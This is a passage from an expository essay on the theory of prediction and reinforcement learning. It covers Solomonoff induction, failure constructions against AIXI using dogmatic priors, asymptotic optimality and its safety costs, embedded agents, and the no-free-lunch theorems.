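The sequences can have any complexity, and the proof takes only a paragraph. A bound of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, or any other computable bound, would also work. So one can prove that a predictor is extremely powerful, as long as the guarantee excludes the sequences that are slowest to compute.

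This predictor has a defeating sequence too, but the generator has to run the predictor for every bit. After 50 bits, the predictor runs about 2⁵¹ programs for up to 2⁵¹ steps each, or some 5 × 10³⁰ steps in all. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 160,000 years to produce the next bit and just as long to predict it, so nobody could use either the generator or the predictor.

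*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a predictor that weights each program by 2^(−length) divided by its running time. If some program generates a sequence in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of n steps for n bits), the number of mistakes this predictor makes on the sequence grows only in proportion to log n.

The predictor must therefore take more than polynomial time. If it didn't, a program could generate its defeating sequence in polynomial time. The predictor would then get every bit of that sequence wrong, which contradicts its making few mistakes on sequences that can be computed in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues show that doubly exponential time is enough in general, and that exponential time is enough when the sequence can be computed in polynomial time.

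### Solomonoff's mixture of all predictors

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed combining all possible predictors instead of choosing one. Sterkenburg's later survey, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), explains the method, starting with a list of all computable predictors. Each predictor i gets a weight w(i) above 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. Solomonoff gave more weight to shorter programs. The combined predictor, called a mixture, outputs the weighted average of all the predictions. After each bit, we multiply every predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. AIXI, an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward, predicts with a mixture of this kind.

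To score predictions, Sterkenburg uses the logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty and 1 for a probability of 1/2. The total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability of x as a whole. The mixture gives x a probability equal to the sum of w(i)Pᵢ(x) over all predictors, which is at least w(i)Pᵢ(x) for any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

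loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i − log₂ w(i).

The mixture's regret, its extra loss compared with predictor i, is therefore at most −log₂ w(i) on any sequence of any length. A predictor with a weight of 1/1,024 can beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total. If that predictor is always certain and right, the mixture will give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times.

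Since this holds for every computable predictor, the mixture is reliable on every computable sequence. Putnam's proof therefore implies that the mixture is not computable. The list of predictors can't be computed, because no program can list exactly those programs that always give an answer.

When a program can generate the list of predictors, the mixture is computable and the guarantee still holds. With 1,000 given predictors and equal weights, the regret is at most 10 bits. Some sequence still makes this smaller mixture lose at least one bit per round, but on that sequence none of the 1,000 predictors has a total loss more than 10 bits below the mixture's.

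### Programs that may stop

Solomonoff also had the idea of including programs that may stop producing output, because a program can list all of these. Leonid Levin made this idea precise around 1970. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input is random coin tosses. M(x0) and M(x1) may add up to less than M(x), because the output may stop after x.

No program computes M exactly, but a program can approximate it from below by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer. A program can also list all the functions of this type (semicomputable semi-measures), and M is one of them. For any other function on the list, M gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that function gives it. So this class has a best member in this sense, which Putnam's proof ruled out for the computable predictors.

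To make predictions, however, we need the probability that the next bit is 1, which is M(x1)/M(x). Better approximations of M raise both the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction may go up or down. Sterkenburg uses a diagonal argument to prove that no program can approximate it from below.

Suppose a program could approximate M's probabilities. A second program could use it to write 1s until the approximation shows that another 1 has a probability above 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat this for ever. Each run of 1s ends, because M learns any computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s for ever. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which had a probability below 1/2. This contradicts M's ability to learn any computable sequence, so no program can approximate M's probabilities.

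A program can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right probability, but without indicating how close they are. To make a prediction, someone must stop the program at some point and use its current estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole method is a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies. A device that solves the halting problem doesn't avoid this problem, because the same proof applies to all predictors that use the device.

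*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes one way to avoid this problem. A reflective oracle, the imaginary device from the discussion of Matching Pennies, can answer at random when any definite answer would be false. Predictors that use such an oracle do have a best member in their class. It also learns partial patterns that M can miss, such as a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no rule.

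A program can query the device for the bit to which this best predictor assigns the higher probability, then output the other one. Each time the predictor favors the wrong bit, its loss is at least one bit greater than that of a predictor with access to the program. Its regret has a fixed bound, so this can happen only a limited number of times. After that, the predictor assigns each bit a probability of exactly 1/2, the device answers at random, and the program's output is in effect a coin toss. However, no program can fully implement this device.

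### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's mixture also depends on which universal machine we choose, because the machine determines which programs are short. After ten 0s, most people would expect another 0. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. But we could design a language in which the switching program is shorter, and a mixture based on that language might predict a 1.

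Defenders reply that the choice of universal machine doesn't matter in the long run. Any universal machine can imitate any other, so each mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. This implies that their predictions almost surely converge. When critics object that the mixture is uncomputable, defenders reply that we can approximate it, for instance by limiting how long each program runs.

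Neth argues that the two replies are incompatible. A usable approximation is a computable predictor, so it has a defeating sequence. The approximation gives the first n bits of that sequence a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, and therefore the whole sequence a probability of 0. Another approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability, so convergence is no longer guaranteed. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, the second approximation must then give some probability to their disagreement growing to the maximum as both receive the same data. Solomonoff's method therefore cannot have both guaranteed convergence and computability.

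This is a good argument against calling any usable version of the method universal or objective, but a weaker reason to expect lasting disagreement in practice. If two approximations both give some probability to the actual sequence, they both converge on the correct bits, so they can disagree forever only if at least one ruled out that sequence from the start. A crude predictor can rule out even an ordinary sequence like 0, 0, 0, 0. But if both approximations give some probability to every sequence that a fast program can generate, they will eventually agree on all of those sequences.

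Neth notes that convergence may also come too late to be useful, because a guarantee of eventual convergence doesn't determine what to predict after ten 0s. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's mixture for some choice of machine and time limit. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out almost nothing. Sterkenburg thinks it is more helpful to ask which assumptions a learning method makes and which data they suit.

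### Competing with a list of experts

A less ambitious goal is to do almost as well as the best of a fixed list of predictors, which researchers call experts even when they are very simple. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a deterministic method that must name a single bit can fail even at this. For example, suppose one expert always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. If the environment waits for each prediction and then reveals the opposite bit, the method is wrong in all T rounds. One of the two bits occurs in at least half the rounds, so the expert that always predicts it is wrong at most T/2 times.

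*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) explains two ways to avoid this result. One is to assume that some expert on the list is always right. The method can then follow the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever that majority is wrong, at least half of these experts drop out. With 1,000 experts, the method makes at most nine mistakes, and it doesn't need randomness.

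The other way is to choose predictions by coin tosses that stay hidden until the environment has fixed its bit, as in the bit game. This is a reasonable model of spam filtering, where senders adapt to the filter but can't see its future random choices.

*Agnostic Online Learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) gives a method of this kind. An expert that has made m mistakes gets weight e^(−ηm), where η is a small positive number. The method predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight on experts that predict 1.

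The proof keeps track of the total weight Z, which starts at N, the number of experts. In each round, ln Z falls by at least η times the probability of a mistake, minus η²/8. So if L is the expected number of mistakes over T rounds, ln Z ends at no more than ln N − ηL + η²T/8. But Z is also at least the weight of the best expert, so ln Z is at least −ηm*, where m* is the best expert's number of mistakes. Combining these gives

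L − m* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side reaches its minimum, √((T/2) ln N), when η is √(8 ln N / T). With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 7 per cent. The expected regret is at most 186 mistakes, so if the best expert makes 2,000 mistakes, the method makes at most 2,186 on average. Over 40,000 rounds the bound doubles to 372, so the bound on regret per round is halved.

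An environment that knows the weights can still choose the less likely bit in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the method will then be wrong at least 5,000 times on average, but every expert on the list will be wrong at least 4,814 times.

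## Universal priors that make an ideal agent fail

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can learn from every mistake. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can stay wrong forever about actions it never tries. This difference matters for AIXI, the reward-maximizing agent Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, which predicts with a mixture like Solomonoff's.

The environment in the bit game wins by running the agent's program. No computable environment can do this to AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's choices. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing only AIXI's prior weights, and not how it chooses actions, can still make it fail.

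### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which includes all the computable ones. Each environment ν has a starting weight w(ν) above 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. The standard weight is 2^(−K(ν)), so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. The weighted sum of these environments is the universal mixture, ξ. After each round, AIXI updates the weights the same way Solomonoff's mixture does.

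The value V(π, ν) of a policy π in an environment ν is the policy's expected discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round gives a value of 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in ξ.

Legg and Hutter described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for a policy adds up its values in all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

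Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

This sum equals the value of π in ξ. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score, as long as the test uses the same weights as the agent. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the environments include "hell", which gives a reward of 0 in every round, and "heaven", which gives a reward of 1.

### The dogmatic prior

Take any deterministic policy π that a program can carry out, however foolish. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays 0 in that round and in every later one. They then give AIXI a new mixture,

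ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal prior, because ξ gives every environment some weight and ξ′ therefore does too.

ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. ν's share of the weight stays at ½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε), and ξ's share stays at ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99 per cent sure of ν in the first round and is still 99 per cent sure after a million rounds.

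For AIXI, departing from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Since ξ has a share of only ε/(1 + ε), departing is worth less than ε overall. In both environments, following π is worth π's expected reward under ξ. If this is more than ε, AIXI follows π. With ε = 0.01, departing is worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI follows π unless it expects π to earn 1 per cent of the maximum or less.

A single departure could show that the threat is false, since any reward above 0 afterwards would refute ν. But AIXI never departs, because it is almost certain that it would lose all future reward if it did.

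Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong, so its average reward is 1/3 per round, compared with 1/2 for random guessing. Hutter had proved that AIXI's predictions about the results of its own policy converge to the truth, so AIXI learns that its average reward is about 1/3. This is far more than 0.01, so AIXI keeps following π and getting two out of three bits wrong. Similar priors can keep it pulling the same lever of a slot machine forever, as long as the lever pays something.

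An AIXI that looks only one round ahead does learn to predict. Whenever it expects π to get the next bit wrong, it expects no reward from following π, so it can deviate from π without giving up any expected reward.

The construction uses the program for π, but never uses the agent's output or reverses its choice. It assumes only that the agent maximizes expected reward under the given prior. AIXI's goal isn't at fault either, because AIXI pursues reward correctly given its beliefs.

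### Scrambled actions and unprovable programs

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent that has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m rounds. They change the universal machine so that every program begins with m extra bits, one for each round. If the bit for a round is 0, the machine passes the agent's action on to the environment, and if it is 1, the machine passes on the opposite action. All strings of m bits have the same weight, so the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does. Experience doesn't help, because past rounds contain no information about the bits for later ones. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine does reverse some of the agent's actions, but it does so at random, regardless of which action the agent chose.

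Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds a prior based on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The prior targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl first searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. In each round, it runs these programs for a limited time and follows the one with the highest estimate.

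Leike's machine works like an ordinary universal machine, except that it first spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a promised value of 2, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. This never happens, because Peano arithmetic is consistent. But to verify any program on this machine, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that the search never succeeds. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which it cannot do. AIXItl therefore verifies no programs and has nothing to run.

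Building this machine requires knowing only which formal system the agent uses for its proofs. An agent that used set theory could verify programs on this machine, but would fail on one that searches for contradictions in set theory. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated anyway, because a program can approximate AIXI without searching for proofs.

### Scoring near the bottom

The dogmatic prior can also bring AIXI close to the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score. The policy that minimizes expected reward in ξ has that score. No program can carry out this policy exactly, but a program can store its actions for the first k rounds in a table. With γ = 0.95, the rounds after the hundredth carry only 0.6 per cent of the total weight, so a table for 100 rounds comes very close to the minimum. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI follow the table. This requires ε to be smaller than any reward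 the agent might expect from the policy during those rounds, an amount that may be extremely small but is never 0.

One can also make AIXI fail by keeping its prior and changing how the test weights environments. Let a be AIXI's first action, and let one environment give a reward of 0 forever if the agent begins with a, and 1 forever if it begins with anything else. If the test gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.99. This construction does penalize the agent's own choice, but only once, so it requires one action instead of a whole program. A program can include that action as a constant, even though no program can compute all of AIXI's actions.

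Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest score under some choice of weights.

Pareto optimality is a standard without weights, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is too. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. Then at some point the two policies choose different actions after the same history. A "buddy environment" replays that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as π in every environment. The buddy environment depends on only one history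 and one action of π, so it is computable even if π isn't.

Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike replies that none of the optimality results for AIXI is both objective and non-trivial, so AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior.

### A few bits away

One could object that nobody would ever use such priors. Leike and Hutter measure how strange they are by the length of the compilers, the programs that let one universal machine run another's programs. In the table, which includes Leike's addition, U is the ordinary machine and the lengths are upper bounds in bits:

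| Prior | To run U on the rigged machine | To run the rigged machine on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Gödel | 0 | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant |

The indifference prior is far from an ordinary universal prior, since it adds a million bits to every program for an agent with a lifetime of a million rounds. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 adds only seven bits to the programs for ordinary environments, and if π is simple, such as always pulling the first lever, the compiler in the other direction can also be short. This change has little effect on Solomonoff's mixture. If a predictor's starting weight falls to about a hundredth of its former value, the mixture's total regret against that predictor rises by about seven bits. AIXI, however, can lose two-thirds of its reward in every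 round for ever.

Short compilers do not make such a prior likely, however. In an ordinary programming language, a program that punishes departures from π is about as long as one that punishes following π, so the two threats should roughly cancel out. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 instead gives one of these threats 99 per cent of the weight. A designer is unlikely to choose such a prior by accident, but the definition of a universal prior allows it.

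Leike and Hutter recommend treating the rigged machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but found that the probabilities he needed do not exist. Allowing only machines with short compilers to and from some reference machine leaves the same problem of choosing the reference machine.

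### One irreversible choice

Even a reasonable prior cannot protect an agent from traps. Leike gives an example of Hutter's with two environments. In the first, starting with action α leads to a reward of 0 forever, and starting with β to a reward of 1 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. An agent that starts with the wrong action for its environment has a regret of m after m rounds. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action has an expected regret of m/2 in either environment.

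No agent can therefore guarantee, across all environments, that its regret will grow more slowly than the number of rounds. This proof is not diagonal, because it uses the same two environments for every agent, and they contain no information about any agent, whereas the bit game needs a new environment for each one. Each of the two environments has a policy that does perfectly, but an agent can't find out which policy that is before it is too late.

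A less strict standard compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to 0. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap shrinks to 0, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare. Under both versions, an agent stuck in a trap such as hell counts as acting optimally, because nothing it could do would earn more.

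No computable deterministic agent meets even the weak standard in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with the environment from the bit game. A computable agent that uses hidden coin tosses also fails, because it earns at most about 1/2 per round in that environment, while another policy earns 1.

Incomputable deterministic agents can't meet the strong standard either. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and γ is 0.95. Any six consecutive rounds carry just over a quarter of the total weight from their start onward, so an agent that kept returning to runs of six downs would repeatedly fall well short of the best value. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some round T. Lattimore and Hutter change the environment after round T so that the sixth down in a row gives a reward of 1, as does every further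 down in that run. Playing down forever is then worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, but the agent never discovers this and continues to receive at most 1/2.

This environment contains a single number, T, the time after which the agent never performs a certain experiment, and it offers the reward for performing that experiment after T. It does not run the agent or reverse its choices.

### Agents that keep exploring

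Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not meet even the weak standard. He attributed this to the "good enough effect", in which AIXI at some point rates its current policy as good enough and further exploration as not worthwhile.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a small example and a sensible prior. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown round i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "0 forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i, starting from 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

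At first, trying action 1 once is worthwhile, because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries action 1 in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 the agent gets by not trying, so it never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay in round 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on. This failure is much less damning than the dogmatic one, because the agent behaved sensibly given the evidence.

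The repairs add exploration. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, estimates how much it could learn by exploring. If the estimate is above a slowly falling threshold, it takes the most informative actions for a stretch of rounds long enough to cover nearly all the weight it gives to future rewards. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if these stretches take up a shrinking share of its life, but they don't if the agent looks further ahead in proportion to its age. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal when rewards in round k are weighted by 1/(k(k + 1)).

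Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for much simpler problems, explores by chance. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. In the example above, after the failure in round 100, the chance of picking an environment where action 1 already earns a reward approaches 1 in 103. Sooner or later the agent picks one and tries action 1 again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value shrinks to 0. If the environment also lets agents recover from mistakes with losses that shrink over time, and the discounting meets some conditions, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

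An agent can lose a lot of reward in meeting this guarantee. Leike describes a slot machine where the first lever pays 1 − ε, one unknown lever among n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always pulls the first lever has a regret of 10 after 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 500.

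Neither method is known to meet the strong standard. Leike shows that his version of Thompson sampling fails to meet it, because it sometimes commits to a plan that it would do better to abandon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) found an agent that meets the standard in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. They noticed that an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t explores less and less but never stops for good, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Similarly, if an agent plays down with probability t^(−1/6) in round t, its chance of six downs in a row is roughly 1/t, so such runs keep happening. Lattimore and Hutter's proof fails for this agent because there is no round T after which the runs stop.

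A fixed exploration schedule still fails in some environments. If something is visible only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t may never see it, because those probabilities add up to only 1. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, therefore explores more when it expects to learn more. It considers expeditions of every length and decides again each round whether to continue. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls to 0. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided it doesn't become more and more far-sighted. But it weighs environments by their Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can implement it exactly.

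### The cost of trying everything

Leike and Hutter warned that BayesExp must take actions it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes this warning. They assume that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning that no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

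The proof supposes that the agent has carried out some plan n times and will never do so again. There is a computable environment that matches the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the plan's next use. In that environment the agent would never get this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore carry out every computable plan again and again, in every type of situation that keeps recurring.

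If each attempt at one of those plans has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1 per cent, and in the long run it is 0. The agent survives only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of these opportunities incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer do anything dangerous has probably lost most of its abilities. Agents that meet only the weak standard face nearly the same result.

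One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump, because its guarantee also covers environments where people can fly. The danger therefore comes from requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment. An agent with the same fixed goal and a sensible prior can decide that the jump isn't worth the risk, as AIXI does when it stops exploring.

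Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its action. The more it expects to learn, the more often it defers to the mentor. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to 0. Like the methods that compete with a list of experts, Mentee aims to match its mentor rather than the best possible policy. For Mentee to be safe, the mentor must be able to avoid disasters but need not act optimally.

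### Agents inside their environment

AIXI has another weakness because it is uncomputable. It gives weight only to environments that programs can at least approximate from below, and these don't include an environment that contains AIXI itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI therefore cannot consider itself part of its environment or take other AIXI agents into account. Restricting AIXI to computable environments doesn't solve the problem because, by Putnam's argument, the best predictor for a class of computable environments tends to lie outside that class, and so does an agent that relies on it.

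Game theorists call the missing property a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives some weight to what the other players will actually do. Reflective oracles, which can answer at random, make this possible. Leike used them in his thesis to construct a class of policies that contains the best responses to its own members. Wyeth and colleagues extended this work in 2025, showing that in their setting, players who use Thompson sampling in an unknown computable game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. A program can approximate all of these policies more and more closely.

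*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, and simpler universes get more weight. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent treats its own behaviour as evidence about agents like itself. With a reflective oracle, such agents can predict one another consistently, which removes the endless regress in Matching Pennies.

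A grain of truth does not protect an agent from a dogmatic prior, however, because the dogmatic prior also gives some weight to every environment on AIXI's list. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. An agent that never takes an action because it believes the action leads to hell may never discover that the belief is false.

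## No-free-lunch theorems

The constructions so far each make a particular predictor or agent fail. The no-free-lunch theorems instead show that every method gets the same average result over all possible problems. People often cite them to argue that no method can be good at everything. Of the two best-known theorems, one is about searching for a good option and the other is about learning from examples.

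### Search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a search through a finite set of points, each with a value from a finite set. For example, the points might be drug mixtures and the values their recovery rates. The search method checks one point at a time and can use the values it has found to choose the next point. A problem is a function that gives every point a value. The theorem states that, averaged over all problems, any two methods that never check a point twice have the same chance of finding any given sequence of values.

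For example, there are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, a, b and c. In the table, method 1 always checks a, then b, then c. Method 2 checks c first, then a if the value at c is 1, or b if it is 0.

| Values at a, b, c | Method 1 sees | First 1 at step | Method 2 sees | First 1 at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | never | 000 | never |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 100 | 1 |
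| 010 | 010 | 2 | 010 | 2 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 001 | 3 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

Across the eight functions, any method reads each string of three bits exactly once, because the string determines the function. The method's starting point is fixed, so the first bit gives the function's value there. That bit also determines where the method goes next, so the second bit gives the value at that point, and so on. Different functions therefore produce different strings, and since there are eight functions and eight strings, each string occurs once.

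Four of the strings begin with 1, two begin with 01, one is 001 and one has no 1. So every method finds its first 1 on the first step for four functions, on the second step for two, on the third step for one, and never for the remaining one. The same proof works for any finite number of points and values. It also covers randomized methods, since each is equivalent to choosing a deterministic method at random.

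The theorem holds for any goal that depends only on the values found. If the goal is to find a high value, a method that moves towards higher values does no better on average than one that moves towards lower values. But the theorem doesn't account for computing time or cover methods that check the same point more than once.

### Learning from examples

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved a similar theorem for supervised learning, in which a learner sees correctly labelled examples and then has to label new ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is labelled tasty or not, so there are 256 ways to label all eight.

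Suppose the learner has tasted six kinds, which leaves four possibilities for the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. Its average error over the four cases is therefore 1/2, regardless of how the first six kinds tasted.

The theorem covers only errors on kinds the learner hasn't tasted. If the test included the first six kinds, a learner that remembered them would beat one that didn't.

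Wolpert illustrates the theorems with cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher trains each method on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors. Averaged over all problems, the two procedures do equally well on unseen cases. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) admits that it is hard to imagine any scientist preferring anti-cross-validation, and hard to produce actual problems where it does better.

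### Counting cases

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give an example that is closer to the sequences built against predictors. Every morning for three days, we predict whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 deterministic prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every day in the remaining one.

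A diagonal construction runs a method each day and writes down the opposite of its prediction, which produces the history in which the method is always wrong. Over 20 days, this is one of more than a million possible histories. The diagonal argument proves that this history exists, while the no-free-lunch theorem counts it along with all the others, including the one in which the method is always right.

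The no-free-lunch result doesn't require an adversary, or anything in the world that contains a copy of the method's program. It also holds for uncomputable methods, so AIXI would do no better than random guessing. Hidden coin tosses raised the agent's score in the bit game from 0 to 1/2, but they make no difference here because every method already averages 1/2. A diagonal construction identifies one method that fails where another succeeds, whereas all methods have the same average score.

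Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a weaker statement that doesn't involve an average. For any method that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. They count Putnam's diagonal argument as an instance of this. The weaker statement implies that no such method is universal, but some could still be much better than others.

### When the theorem holds

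A no-free-lunch theorem can also hold for an average over a smaller set of functions. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which Christopher Schumacher and colleagues proved in 2001. When all functions in a set are equally likely, every search method does equally well by every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set.

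For example, the set {100, 010, 001} is closed under permutation. Every method needs two checks on average to find the 1. If we remove 001, the set is no longer closed, because shuffling 100 can produce 001. A method that starts with a and then checks b needs 1.5 checks on average, while one that starts with c and then checks a needs 2.5. Of the 255 non-empty sets we can make from the eight functions, only 15 are closed under permutation.

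Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint extended the condition in 2004 to functions that aren't equally likely. Two functions must have the same probability whenever one is a shuffled version of the other. So 100, 010 and 001 must be equally likely, but 000 can have any probability. The theorem can still hold if we know that most drug mixtures don't work, as long as we know nothing about which ones do.

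Many real problems don't meet this condition. Two mixtures that differ by a milligram usually have similar effects, and shuffling the recovery rates among all the mixtures would destroy this pattern. A chemist who has found a promising mixture can therefore do better by trying similar ones next.

When all functions are equally likely, almost all of the probability falls on functions with no pattern. A function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of 1,000 points is a string of 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs of up to 989 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can be produced by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string. The rest are nearly incompressible, like records of coin tosses. Under this uniform distribution, past observations carry no information about new ones, so even after a million 1s in a row, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

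Wolpert denies that his theorems are a reason to make this assumption. He uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing methods, and accepts that some methods work better than others in practice. But he denies that we can justify those methods without an assumption about which problems we will face. Wolpert and Macready add that knowing real problems have some structure isn't enough, because the method has to suit their particular structure. They support this with another theorem, which shows that all methods are also equal when averaged over all probability distributions on problems.

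Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the difficulty up a level, because Wolpert now has to justify giving equal weight to all distributions. They also question whether it makes sense to say that the universe produces learning problems with certain probabilities. I think this reply succeeds against the claim that all methods are equivalent, but it doesn't supply the justification that Wolpert says is missing.

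### Free lunches for simple problems

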